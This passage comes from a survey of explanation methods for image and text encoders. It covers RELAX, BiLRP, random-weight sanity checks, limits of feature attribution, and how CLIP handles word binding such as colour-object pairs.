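Some common tests reward maps that match human expectations. With the supervised encoder, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on a labelled object in 72.6% of one set of photographs, compared with 67.1% for a simple gradient method. In a study with 13 people, RELAX and a variant received 108 of 130 votes for the best explanation. But if an encoder relies on a watermark, a correct map would highlight the watermark and do badly on both tests. The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing pixels, but measured the effect on AlexNet,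 a separate classifier, rather than on the encoders they were explaining.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained a network to count the positions at which two six-digit sequences match, until its error was negligible. The correct explanation consists of the matching digits, and BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods did. This is good evidence for BiLRP on a small network, but the result may not hold for large ones.

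In another experiment, BiLRP showed that the similarity between pairs of faces in VGG-16's last feature layer came from only a few details, such as the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer used more of the face. From this, the researchers suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to recognise people. Classifiers trained to identify 605 people supported this: they were 62% accurate using the earlier layer and 19% accurate using the last.

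Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones is a simple check that can expose heat-map methods that don't work at all. If the map looks the same afterward, it can't show what the network learned. Bertolini and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that some common heat-map methods produce results that don't depend on the network's weights.

Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee a faithful explanation. They cite *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024), which describes fundamental limits of attribution methods. They recommend treating the results of different methods as separate pieces of evidence.

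### Properties that no single pixel or word carries

A heat map shows which pixels the encoder is sensitive to, but several properties may depend on the same pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this with encoders trained to represent properties such as a shape's position and size in separate coordinates. They expected stronger separation to make the coordinates' heat maps differ more. On a dataset of simple shapes, the maps became more alike, probably because a shape's edges reveal both its position and its size.

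Relations between words raise a similar problem. Two captions, such as "a red cube beside a green ball" and "a green cube beside a red ball", can contain exactly the same words and differ only in which colour belongs to which shape. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) analyses such pairs mathematically. A score for each word cannot express the difference between these captions, but scores for pairs of words within a caption might.

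Controlled changes to an input can test whether a representation uses a property that doesn't belong to any single word, such as which colour goes with which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) swaps the colours in a caption and checks which version CLIP places closer to the image. It confirms earlier findings that CLIP treats the caption largely as an unordered collection of words when matching it to an image. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compares heat maps for a picture of coloured shapes. CLIP can pick out objects by colour, but adding a word for an object's location leaves the heat map unchanged.
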